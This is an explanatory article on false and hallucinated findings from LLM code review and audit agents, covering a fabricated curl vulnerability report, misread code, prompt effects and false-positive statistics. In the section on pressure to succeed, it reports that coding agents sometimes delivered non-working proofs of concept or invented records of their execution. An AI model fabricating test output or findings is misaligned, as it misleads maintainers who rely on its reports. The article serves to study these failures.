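# Hallucinated findings in LLM code review and audit agents

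## How language models review code, and the ways a finding can be wrong

In code review, someone other than the author reads source code to catch mistakes before users or attackers run into them. People used to do nearly all of this work, with some help from automatic checkers. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good part of it. Each finding they produce is a claim that a particular piece of code has a particular fault. Some findings are wrong, and a few of the wrong ones describe code or crashes that do not exist.

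LLM reviewers comment on pull requests and audit codebases. A pull request is a change that a developer proposes and others review before it goes into the project. The LLM receives the diff, which shows the added and removed lines, and attaches comments to those lines. The open-source data transfer tool and library curl uses two such reviewers alongside its human ones, as its lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). An audit searches a whole codebase for security flaws, including code that nobody has touched in years. Developers can often dismiss a wrong comment on a pull request immediately because they have just written the code. An audit report may come to a maintainer from a stranger, and someone then has to work out from scratch whether the claim is true.

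### The agent loop

Many current reviewers are agents, in which an LLM runs in a loop, issues commands to tools such as a file search or a terminal, and reads the output. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple audit loop in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They used it at Anthropic with a model that the company gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment without internet access, and give the agent a short instruction that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. Before the agents start, the model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Each agent then focuses on a different file, and the highest-rated files come first.

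A large project is too big for an agent to take in at once (curl has 176,000 lines of C), so the agent searches for a name, opens a file, follows a call into another file, and builds up a partial picture. When it suspects a bug, such as a missing length check before the program copies data, it may run the program on a suitable input, add debugging output, or step through the code in a debugger, and then drop the suspicion or pursue it. It finishes by stating that there is no bug or by writing a report, which in this set-up includes a demonstration and the steps to reproduce the bug. Another agent then gets the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, counted the tool calls of two general coding agents on 24 open-source projects and modules. Anthropic's Claude Code made about 21 for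 each warning it reported, and OpenAI's Codex made about 32.

Tools that review pull requests work in much the same way, but on less code. In Anthropic's tool, as described in *Code Review*, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the candidate findings against the code's behaviour. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. If no findings remain, it posts a notice that it detected no issues. People still decide whether to approve the pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's own pull requests got substantive comments before it adopted the tool, and 54% did afterwards. These figures don't measure how often the tool's comments are correct.

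The written report is also text generated by the same model. The basic agent loop doesn't check the report against the files the agent opened or the output it received, and the agent may skip the test. Verification steps are meant to add these missing checks.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and ratings

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave incorrectly. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to cause harm under the project's threat model. The threat model states what the project trusts, what it defends against and what it leaves out of scope. Later changes to the code can turn a bug into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues describe a bug in the video library FFmpeg that dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code.

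A severity rating describes how much harm a vulnerability could do and how easily. curl's vulnerability disclosure policy uses four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), while many other organisations use CVSS, which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A CVE record is a uniquely numbered public entry for one known vulnerability. Some projects, including curl, can assign these numbers themselves.

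A static analyser looks for faults in source code without running it, by matching patterns or tracing data from an untrusted input to a sensitive operation. Such tools are older than LLM reviewers and also raise false alarms. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that makes the claimed fault happen. It is the closest thing to evidence that a report can include, provided somebody runs it.

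### A fabricated finding: the invented curl report

A fabricated finding rests on code, behaviour or test output that does not exist. Stenberg describes a purely fabricated report to curl in the slides of an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Under the heading "LIES", he lists its faults: the function it blamed did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. He had shown the same list in a February talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026). Brockmeier's account of that talk, *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), identifies the report.

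On 4 May 2025, a user named evilginx filed *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025) through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. evilginx claimed to have found a memory-corruption flaw in how curl 8.13.0 handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, with a stated risk of High. The submission had all the parts of a good report: a patch that makes a test server send two data streams that depend on each other, scripts to start the attack, and instructions for running curl under the debugger GDB, with a crash inside a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The processor register r15 supposedly held `0x4141414141414141`, which is the letter A eight times in ASCII. The malicious server sends long runs of that letter, so an engineer would naturally conclude that the attacker's data had overwritten memory.

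The report's details are consistent with each other but don't match curl's code. Even the function's name is plausible, since ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. The crash appears under the words "Expected Output", which in hindsight is a warning sign, though honest instructions for reproducing a bug often use the same phrase. Searching the source for the function's name would have quickly exposed the report. Stenberg told the February audience that he lost far too much time on it, which he put down to his inexperience with such reports. The project closed it as not applicable.

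curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) is a genuine report on a related subject. It is the advisory for CVE-2026-10536, a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using memory it has already released. An application triggers it by setting one of two rarely used stream-dependency options, then calling `curl_easy_reset()` and then `curl_easy_cleanup()`. A build of curl with a memory checker raises an error at that point. The terms are as hard to follow as those in the invented report, but these functions exist and the sequence does what the advisory describes.

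### Wrong findings about real code

A model that has been given the code probably misreads it more often than it invents something outright. *Beyond True or False* (2026) classified the reasoning errors of ten LLMs in vulnerability reports and found that the models largely stayed faithful to the code they received, but erred mainly in understanding it and drawing inferences from it. These errors produce misread findings, which point to real code but are wrong about what it does.

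Li and colleagues give an example from Claude Code. A function named `create_cache` allocates memory and can return early without releasing it, and Claude Code reported a memory leak. As a description of that one function this is accurate. But when `create_cache` fails, the function that called it jumps to its own error handling, which releases the memory. The agent had not followed the matter into the caller. Static analysers make this mistake too: in the same study such cut-off context was the main cause of 252 of 704 false positives from the analyser CodeQL, against 20 of Claude Code's 103. (Codex assigned most of these causes, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.)

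A misreading can also get an issue exactly backwards. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes one such finding that curl received in November 2026. The recommended patch would have removed correct code and introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned of.

Models that review code against a written requirement can misread the requirement rather than the code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. Models may misread what the requirement asks for, dwell on extreme cases it never mentions, add a constraint that nobody stated, or speculate about a runtime error without any evidence in the code. Adding a constraint is a sort of fabrication, although the model invents a rule rather than code.

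Some findings describe a fault that would be real if the program could reach it. In an example from *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an LLM flagged an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into a query, because a variable in the query could take its value from a browser cookie. It takes that value only if (7 × 18) + 106 is not greater than 200. The sum is 232, so the dangerous branch never runs. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in the text editor vim, which has two versions of one function for two operating systems. An LLM traced a path through both, but no single build of vim contains both. These findings could also be called misreadings, since a model that had worked out the conditions would not have reported them. Unreachable faults are still a useful separate category, because a fault can be unreachable for reasons outside the code. For example, curl's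 policy excludes flaws that nobody could practically trigger on existing hardware.

A finding can also be wrong because it treats documented behaviour as a defect, even if it describes that behaviour correctly. A library's documentation tells application programmers, among other things, what they must handle themselves. In May 2026, curl received the results of a scan with Anthropic's Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one and judged three to be false positives because they highlighted shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

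The team judged the remaining item "just a bug". This is the usual kind of misclassified finding, in which the model describes the code's behaviour correctly but wrongly calls it a vulnerability or misjudges how serious it is. Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends on the threat model, and the answer can surprise an outsider. The curl project, for example, usually doesn't treat a bug as a security problem if it only lets a malicious server crash curl. The reasoning in its policy is that a malicious server can already stall a transfer or flood the client with data, and that applications have to cope with crashes anyway. Another project might classify a bug in the same code differently.

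Severity ratings can be wrong for similar reasons. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running workflows, as Critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 (Low) because an attacker must already control a part of the system that holds a privileged internal credential. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* compares the model's ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers for 27 findings that had CVE numbers. The model rated 13 too high and one too low. Carlini and colleagues report much closer agreement, with the model's ratings exactly matching those of expert contractors on 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, so both results may be right. Outside contractors may also misjudge severity in the same way as the model, since both lack information about how people actually deploy the software.

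A duplicate is a correct finding that somebody has already reported. It belongs to none of the classes above, but it still takes up a maintainer's time, because the maintainer must understand the report before recognising it as a duplicate. Duplicates become more common when several people run the same tools on the same code. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes a variant in which an LLM reports a flaw as new although the project quietly fixed it years ago. If the fix never got a CVE record, a search of the public databases will not show that the flaw was already known.

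### What "hallucinated" covers

Strictly, the word "hallucinated" fits fabricated and misread findings, where the claim about the code is false, but even this sense has more than one formal definition. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits a review comment into claims and tests each against the diff. Unless the diff fully supports every claim, the whole comment counts as hallucinated. In the paper's example, a comment warns about SQL injection on a change that contains no SQL and only replaces a synchronous call with an asynchronous one. The test easily catches that comment, but applied literally, it would also label a true remark about a function elsewhere in the project as hallucinated, because the evidence lies outside the diff. The test measures whether the diff supports a comment, which usually, but not always, matches whether the comment is true.

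Most published counts of false positives use a looser definition. They include every finding that the evaluation's judge rejects, and a judge who asks "is this a vulnerability?" will reject documented behaviour and ordinary bugs as well as invented findings. For example, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in November 2026. The maintainers rejected 40, but 36 of those were real bugs, so the false-positive share is 89% on the loose count and at most 9% on the strict one. The popular term "slop" is looser still. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* applies it to inflated minor issues and rewritten old flaws, whereas Stenberg, in *ignore the slop* (2026), declines to use it for the AI-assisted reports curl now gets, because they are typically accurate.

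The mix of errors has also changed. Stenberg writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared from curl's queue since spring 2026, but that AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity. A high rejection rate from 2025 and an equally high one from late 2026 may therefore reflect quite different mistakes. Precision, the share of reported findings that are correct, also means little unless the reader knows who judged the findings and by what standard.

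The opposite failure is an incomplete check, in which a model misses a real fault or reports that it examined code it never opened. The maintainer has no claim to refute, and a report of no issues looks the same whether the code is sound or the reviewer skipped half of it.

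## Why models report faults that are not there

A false finding often begins with a correct observation about a line of code. Whether the line is faulty depends on another fact, such as what calls the function or where a value comes from, and the model assumes that fact instead of checking it. *Beyond True or False* lists 12 kinds of reasoning failure in LLM vulnerability reports, covering where the model directs its analysis, how it reads the code, how it draws conclusions, and biases in how it generates text. One finding can have several of these causes.

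### A null-pointer warning, step by step

In C, a pointer holds the address of some data, or the special value NULL if there is no data. A program that reads or writes through a null pointer usually crashes. Suppose that a developer changes one function in an (invented) web server, and an LLM reviews the diff:

```diff
--- a/session.c
+++ b/session.c
 void session_touch(struct session *s)
 {
     s->last_seen = time(NULL);
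+    s->hits++;
 }
```

The reviewer comments on the new line: "Possible null pointer. This crashes the server if `s` is NULL. Add a check."

The model saw a function that takes a pointer and uses it without testing it, and so far it is right. It then inferred that `s` can be NULL when the program reaches this line, but the diff contains no evidence for or against that. The answer is in `server.c`, which contains the only call to the function:

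```c
struct session *s = session_find(id);
if (s == NULL)
    return send_error(conn, 404);
session_touch(s);
```

If there is no matching session, the server sends an error and never reaches `session_touch`. The comment is a misread finding, because the line exists but can't crash this way. Searching the repository for `session_touch` would have shown this within seconds.

The search must cover every caller, because the warning would be right if another file called the function without a check. If the function belonged to a library that other people's programs call, the reviewer would also have to check whether the documentation allows callers to pass NULL. The comment is also harder to dismiss because its wording, "This crashes if `s` is NULL", is literally true, and some developers would add the check just in case.

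Code can be safe without a check because the function it calls guarantees a valid result. Li and colleagues ran the static analyser CodeQL on the multimedia project GPAC and got 6,345 null-pointer warnings. Of these, 4,827 arose because the project's functions never return NULL when developers use them as intended, so the calling code doesn't check for it. An LLM that doesn't know this convention can make the same mistake.

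Giving the model more code helps only if the code is relevant. Some review tools search the repository for text that resembles the diff and add the results to the prompt. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review with access to the whole repository, attributes hallucinations in one such tool mainly to irrelevant search results. The model then had little useful context beyond the diff, and reliably caught only problems visible there, such as spelling errors and code style violations. In the web server example, a text search might return other files that mention `last_seen` and miss `server.c`. An agent can instead look for the callers when it needs them.

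### The CodeRabbit field study

In practice, not seeing other files may explain only a small part of false findings. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers replied to CodeRabbit, a popular tool that posts LLM-written review comments on GitHub. The study covered 31,073 comments with replies from 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Many of the rejected comments were technically valid but went against a deliberate trade-off or a personal preference. Developers rejected 7,570 comments, about 24% of the total, because the supposed problem was not a defect.

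The researchers attributed these false positives to four causes:

| Cause | Share of the 7,570 false positives |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the code under review | 43.4% |
| Misunderstanding the system's design or behaviour | 43.0% |
| Not seeing relevant code in other files | 10.3% |
| Not knowing about the project's development process | 3.3% |

CodeRabbit misunderstood the code under review when it warned that a helper function used two names the file did not import. The developer replied that the function no longer existed. In another case, CodeRabbit reported that some new endpoint types had no validation, but a method of a different class, in another file, validated them.

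In this study, the developer who wrote the code is the judge, and developers can be wrong. As an example of a misunderstood design, Lin and colleagues cite a security warning against setting a field called `state` to a Slack user ID. The developer answered that a later step needed the ID. That explains why the ID was there but doesn't show that it was safe to put it there, so the warning may have been right.

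The 10.3% figure probably understates the problem for simpler tools. CodeRabbit copies the repository and maps the dependencies in its code before it comments, whereas a reviewer that sees only the diff can't look up a caller. The categories also overlap, since not reading the files that implement a system can lead a model to misunderstand its design. The sample includes only the roughly 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that got a reply, and GPT-5.1 classified most of the replies. Its labels agreed substantially with the researchers' on a sample of 297.

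### Familiar patterns and overlooked checks

Some operations appear in so many known vulnerabilities that their mere presence can prompt a warning. For example:

```c
size_t n = smaller_of(len, sizeof buf);
memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

The function `memcpy` copies `n` bytes into `buf` without checking whether they fit, so a missing length check before it is a well-known cause of memory corruption. If the code first uses `smaller_of` to limit `n` to the size of the buffer, the copy is safe. But a model may still report that the check is missing, because the limit doesn't look like the usual `if` statement.

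*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that models with extra training flag code that lacks an explicit check without verifying whether the check is implicit, happens elsewhere or is unnecessary. Most of their false positives looked like misread control flow (the order in which a program runs its instructions) or invented behaviour of library functions. An LLM assigned these categories, and the paper cautions that they describe visible errors, not what happens inside the fine-tuned models. In *Beyond True or False*, reasoning failures became more common when only the surface of the code changed, which suggests that even correct answers often depend on how the code looks.

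A variable's name can be enough to mislead a model. In C++, the keyword `new` allocates memory. Li and colleagues describe an LLM that took a variable called `new` for a pointer to freshly allocated memory and warned that it might be NULL. They classify this as mistaking a harmless point in the program for one that matters to the vulnerability. They recorded such mistakes as the main cause of 63% of the 5,896 false positives they classified, from LLM-based tools and static analysers together. However, their method favours this category, because when a finding contained several errors they counted only the first one on a fixed list, and this error headed the list. For Claude Code alone, the share was 42%, and another 18% came from overlooking checks, clean-up code and similar safeguards.

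How a stronger model changes the mix of errors depends on what the tool uses it for. IRIS, one of the tools in the study, uses an LLM to identify functions that supply untrusted data or do something sensitive with it, and CodeQL to trace the paths between them. Among the warnings that Li and colleagues examined, IRIS with GPT-4 had 1,870 false positives, 1,640 of them from misidentified program points. With GPT-5.4 it had 211, of which 116 had this cause. False positives from overlooked safeguards fell much less, from 80 to 45. In RepoAudit, another tool in the study, the LLM itself analyses the suspicious paths. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit's false positives from misidentified program points rose from 226 to 296, while those from overlooked safeguards fell from 53 to 14.

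A model may also apply an outdated rule. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code. A bug report correctly stated that Wasmtime calls a Rust memory-copying function with a null pointer and a size of zero, but claimed that this was undefined behaviour, meaning the language guarantees nothing about what happens next. An agent checking the report compared two versions of the Rust documentation and found that the rule had changed, so the report was false. Reading more of Wasmtime's code would not have revealed this, and a second model might have learned the same outdated rule.

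### Values an attacker does not control

Many faults are vulnerabilities only if an attacker can choose a particular value. The following code is a simplified version of a test case in *Sifting the Noise*:

```java
String name = wrapper.getTheValue("file");
File f = new File(TESTFILES_DIR, name);
```

If an attacker could choose `name`, a value such as `../../secret` might open a file outside the intended directory. An LLM that looked only at the file with this code assumed that the wrapper returned user input. An agent opened `SeparateClassRequest.java` and saw that `getTheValue()` always returns the constant `"bar"`. It then checked that no later step reintroduced user data and that the base directory was fixed.

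The assumption is a sensible guess from the first file alone, but it is a mistake to report it as a vulnerability without tracing the value to its source. Few real programs have a function that always returns `"bar"`, but many have values that only an administrator or another trusted part of the system can set. The Temporal Server flaw that Mythos rated Critical is a milder case because the code really was at fault.

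Zhao and colleagues name incomplete code analysis, wrong assumptions about system behaviour and overstated consequences as sources of errors in bug reports. These can easily occur together. For example, a model that hasn't traced where a value comes from may assume it comes from the internet, then describe what a remote attacker could do with it.

### Prompts that suggest a fault

The instruction "find the vulnerability in this function" implies that there is one, so answering "none" can look like failing the task. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how such wording affects eight models. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, and changed only the text around the code. One prompt told the model to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines, and another told it to identify potential violations of them.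 Every model flagged more of the harmless functions with the second prompt, by between 8 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 30 (Qwen3 Coder Next). GPT-5.2 flagged 79% of harmless functions with the first prompt and 93% with the second.

The models also caught more of the real vulnerabilities, but across all the experiments with these functions, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point in the false-positive rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the prompt to a volume knob because it changes how readily a model reports a fault but not how well it tells vulnerable code from harmless code.

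The researchers also told the models about the consequences of a mistake. Compared with a neutral prompt, warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a serious breach barely changed average recall, while describing the benefits of recognising safe code and avoiding false alarms lowered it by 25 points. The researchers think this is because models already associate security review with the danger of missing something. If so, even a neutral request for a security review may encourage false findings.

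A model may call code vulnerable because of how the prompt describes it, then invent a fault to justify the verdict. GPT-5.2 judged nine vulnerable functions safe with a neutral prompt but vulnerable when the prompt attributed them to a principal security engineer. (Most of the other models became less suspicious of code by such an author.) GPT-5.2 identified the actual vulnerability in only two of the nine, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. In one case, duplicate names in the input could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a nonexistent problem, a potential dangling pointer (a pointer to memory that is no longer valid). Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but an evaluation that scored only the verdicts would have counted all nine as correct.

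These experiments are harsher than a normal review because the models had no tools and could use at most ten words to explain their answer. The high false-positive rates are therefore weak evidence about agents that can explore a repository. The differences between prompts are more informative.

Asking for a fix can have a similar effect. Consider a function that has to return the average of a non-empty list:

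```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) argues that asking a model to explain and fix faults, as well as judge the code, biases it towards assuming a defect. Suppose a function meets its requirement, which rules out empty lists, but would divide by zero if given one. The model might report the division by zero as a fault and add a check for an empty list. The paper proposes prompts that do not require a fix. In one of them, the model first lists what the requirement demands and then checks the code against each item.

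Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured this effect in six recent models on short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. This rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain their answer, and to 16.0% when they had to propose a fix as well. Many of these rejected programs contained real bugs. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rates were 3.7% for the verdict alone and 5.9% for the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix.

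The study repeats an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, in which older models rejected 41.9% and 60.7% of programs labelled correct under the same two prompts. Some of those rejections must also have been right, because some of the labels were wrong. But Farrag's models rejected only 14.9% and 20.3% with the original programs and scoring, so wrong labels explain only part of the difference between the studies. Newer models therefore seem much less prone to this error, although the longer prompt still raises their rejection rate by a similar proportion. The tasks were also easier to judge than a typical security audit, because each program was short and came with a written requirement.

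Other context in the prompt can mislead a model too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on code smells (signs of poor design) in which models accepted false premises in the prompt unless instructed to reason from the evidence first.

Pressure to succeed can also lead to fabricated findings. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary coding agents, when told to produce a proof of concept for a suspected bug, sometimes delivered one that did not work or made up the record of its execution. They attribute this to LLMs being rewarded for output that appears successful, even if it is wrong. This could produce a made-up debugger session like the one in the invented curl report.

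### What a project trusts

A model can understand a piece of code perfectly and still not know whether it is a vulnerability. Take a build tool that runs a command from its own configuration file:

```python
config = load_config("/etc/builder.conf")
subprocess.run(config["post_build"], shell=True)
```

Suppose a tool reads a file, and anyone who can edit that file can make the tool run any command. If only the machine's administrator can edit it, this is harmless, because the administrator can run any command anyway. If a website fills in the file from a form that its users submit, it is a serious vulnerability. The code is the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs the project's threat model to tell them apart. Without one, it may report all such code. A threat model should help to prevent errors of this kind, which made up most of the OSS-Scanner findings that curl rejected.

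The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the most extensive use of threat models for this purpose. The foundation supports many open-source projects. Over three days in August 2026, its staff and volunteers scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5. They had invited projects to write threat models beforehand, and the committees in charge of 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories in total, signed up.

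Each committee described the most important components and the security boundaries that should hold. It also recorded what the project trusts by design, what it leaves to the people who run the software, and what is out of scope. The security team drafted individual threat models from a template with the help of an AI tool, and the committees checked and completed them. The team then checked that every threat model was correct and matched the code as written before the scanner received it.

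Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scans without one. The foundation attributes this to the model spending its effort on the most important parts of the system instead of rediscovering documented design decisions. The saving doesn't measure how many false findings the threat models prevented. The foundation reports "low levels of false positives" but gives no rate. It was also still sending findings to the projects, which are best placed to judge them, and had yet to gather their feedback.

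The Apache Software Foundation makes a stronger claim about a separate audit system it had run since early 2026. It says that information about a project's security, architecture, coding standards and deployment "drastically reduced" the false positives in the final reports, along with some completely wrong inferences. It gives no figures for this either. The claim is plausible because false findings arise partly when a model doesn't know how the audited software works or what it trusts, and the guidance covers both. The guidance would not help when a model misreads a line or overlooks a caller, unless it happened to mention that line or caller.

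A threat model also doesn't guarantee that the scanner will follow it. The foundation plans extra reviews to remove findings that the threat models rule out, so some evidently got through. A mistake in the threat model could do more harm, because if it wrongly described user input as trusted, the scanner might leave out a real vulnerability and maintainers would have no report to question.

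## How false-positive rates are calculated

Strictly, the false-positive rate is the share of sound code that a reviewer wrongly flags. Many people also use the term for the share of a reviewer's findings that are wrong, which can be a very different number. The Apache Software Foundation referred to "low levels of false positives" without giving a number, and readers would also have needed to know what that number was a share of.

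### Four rates and the base rate

Suppose that a reviewer examines 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. It flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the sound ones. On average, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 8 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 10 |
| Sound | 49.5 (false positives, FP) | 940.5 (true negatives, TN) | 990 |

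The usual rates all come from these four numbers:

| Rate | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 49.5 / 990 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8 / 57.5 ≈ 14% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 49.5 / 57.5 ≈ 86% |

The reviewer wrongly flags only one sound function in 20, but six out of seven of its findings are false. Sound functions outnumber vulnerable ones 99 to 1, so even the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the vulnerable functions it finds. The share of findings that are false is called the false discovery rate. It equals one minus precision, and it is what people usually mean when they use "false-positive rate" loosely.

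Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of the code that is faulty. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If half of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the same reviewer would produce 400 true findings and 25 false ones, for a precision of 94%. Precision measured on a test set that is half vulnerable is therefore a poor guide to precision in an audit of ordinary code. If only 10 of the functions were vulnerable, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the findings to be right.

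Wrong labels in a test set can distort precision too. Farrag considers 100 submitted programs, 10 of them buggy. At the corrected rates, models that also explain and fix faults would flag nearly all of the buggy programs and wrongly reject about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about 65% of their rejections would be right. With the original labels and scoring, they would seem to wrongly reject about 18 correct programs, and their precision would seem to be only 35% if they caught as many bugs.

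The strict false-positive rate is hard to measure on real projects because it requires code known to be sound. In a March 2026 email to the Linux kernel's mailing list, Roman Gushchin, a developer of Sashiko, an agent system that reviews kernel changes, wished for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to test it on. Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, doubted that the kernel had any, and Gushchin agreed that this was the difficulty.

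An audit has no natural unit for counting sound code. If an agent reports one false finding in a sound file with 50 functions, its false-positive rate is 100% by file but 2% by function. Most published rates for real projects avoid this problem because they measure the share of findings that are false, which is the false discovery rate.

### Heelan's experiment: runs and reports

The unit of counting matters just as much when a model examines the same code repeatedly. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes security researcher Sean Heelan's test of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel. The model had no tools and received about 3,300 lines of code containing a use-after-free bug that Heelan had already found by hand. Heelan asked it to look for bugs of this type, told it to prefer no report to a false one, and ran the test 100 times.

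o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false positives. The three numbers add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report, but this makes little difference to the rates:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the flaw | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| False reports per run | 28 / 100 | 28% |
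| False reports as a share of all reports | 28 / 36 | 78% |

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites the experiment as having "an approximate 28% FP rate". This figure is the number of false reports divided by the number of runs. Only 22% of o3's reports were correct, though a reader could easily infer 72% from the quoted rate. The figure is also not a false-positive rate in the strict sense, because every run examined the same vulnerable code and o3 had no sound code to flag.

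Merging duplicate reports would change the result again. The eight correct reports all describe one flaw. If the 28 false reports made 28 different claims, 1 of the 29 distinct claims would be correct, or about 3%. If the false reports all made the same claim, 1 of 2 would be correct. Heelan's post doesn't include a count of distinct claims.

Repeated runs also raise the chance of finding the flaw at least once. If each run has an independent 8% chance, 28 runs together have a 90% chance, but they would also produce about eight false reports. A recall of 8% per run may therefore be enough for someone who can afford many runs and can easily check the results.

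### Reviews and individual comments

A similar ambiguity arose over Sashiko. Andrew Morton, who collects memory-management patches for the kernel, pointed patch authors to Sashiko's reviews and later tallied their replies. In 22 cases the author said the patches needed changes, in 2 the author said they didn't, and 1 reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 authors had not answered. Morton called this a "really high hit rate".

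Stoakes disagreed in a reply on 24 March 2026. The rate was 22 out of 35, or about 63%, when 10 unanswered cases were included, and a review counted as a hit if even one of its comments was right. Stoakes estimated that about half of the individual comments were valid. The two figures are compatible, since a review with four comments has a 94% chance of containing at least one correct comment if each has an independent 50% chance of being right. The code's author still has to read all four, so the rate per comment is a better guide to the work involved.

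### Where the right answers come from

All of these rates require a ground truth, meaning a list of real faults or a set of verdicts on the findings. Evaluators get it in several ways, each with its own bias.

One way is to plant faults in existing material. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model inserted 150 errors into 30 artifacts and recorded where each was, so the evaluators knew exactly which planted errors a reviewer had missed. But artificial faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests LLM reviewers on hardware designs, reports that artificial faults concealed how often the models missed bugs, and recommends using real defects where possible.

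Evaluators can instead use bugs that developers later fixed. Sashiko's developers tested it on merged kernel patches that later needed a fix, and it caught about half of the bugs, according to Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. Paf points out that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and that the bugs were important enough for someone to fix later. This makes the test demanding but unrepresentative, because it leaves out bugs that reviewers caught in time and bugs that nobody has noticed yet. The test also measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many of Sashiko's other comments were wrong.

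A third method pairs vulnerable code with its patched version, or a buggy program with a correct one. Evaluators can then measure the strict false-positive rate and identify models that judge code by its appearance, since the two versions look much alike. However, half of the items are faulty by design, so the measured precision doesn't apply to ordinary code. The patch also removes only one known flaw, so if the model reports another flaw that remains, the evaluation counts a correct finding as a false positive.

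The labels on such pairs can also be wrong. Farrag audited the programs from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* and found that the test code for one of the three collections defined its checks but never ran them. Even after an audit with stronger tests, specific counterexamples exposed defects in another 79 programs. The same collection has 533 pairs but only 91 distinct requirements, so one wrong label on a recurring program could count against a model several times.

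Experts can judge findings that are not on any answer list. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard is the largest example. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This figure is the precision of the reviewed findings, although Anthropic calls it the "true positive rate", which in statistics normally means recall.

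The standard for these verdicts is fairly generous. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as confirmed. A maintainer might decline to fix a real bug because it falls outside the project's threat model, so the firms may confirm findings that the maintainers would not call vulnerabilities. Anthropic also acknowledges that the firms' verdicts may sometimes be wrong.

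The security company VulnCheck, in *anthropic glasswing receipts*, questions an earlier figure of 91.4% because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The ledger counts are weak evidence against the rate, since a duplicate can describe a real bug and maintainers take time to fix bugs. But they are a good reason not to read 94.2% as the share of findings that are new and worth fixing.

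### Real discoveries that count as false positives

An incomplete list of known faults makes a reviewer look worse than it is. Suppose a reviewer reports ten faults, of which six are real, but the list contains only two of those six. The reviewer's measured precision is then 20% instead of 60%.

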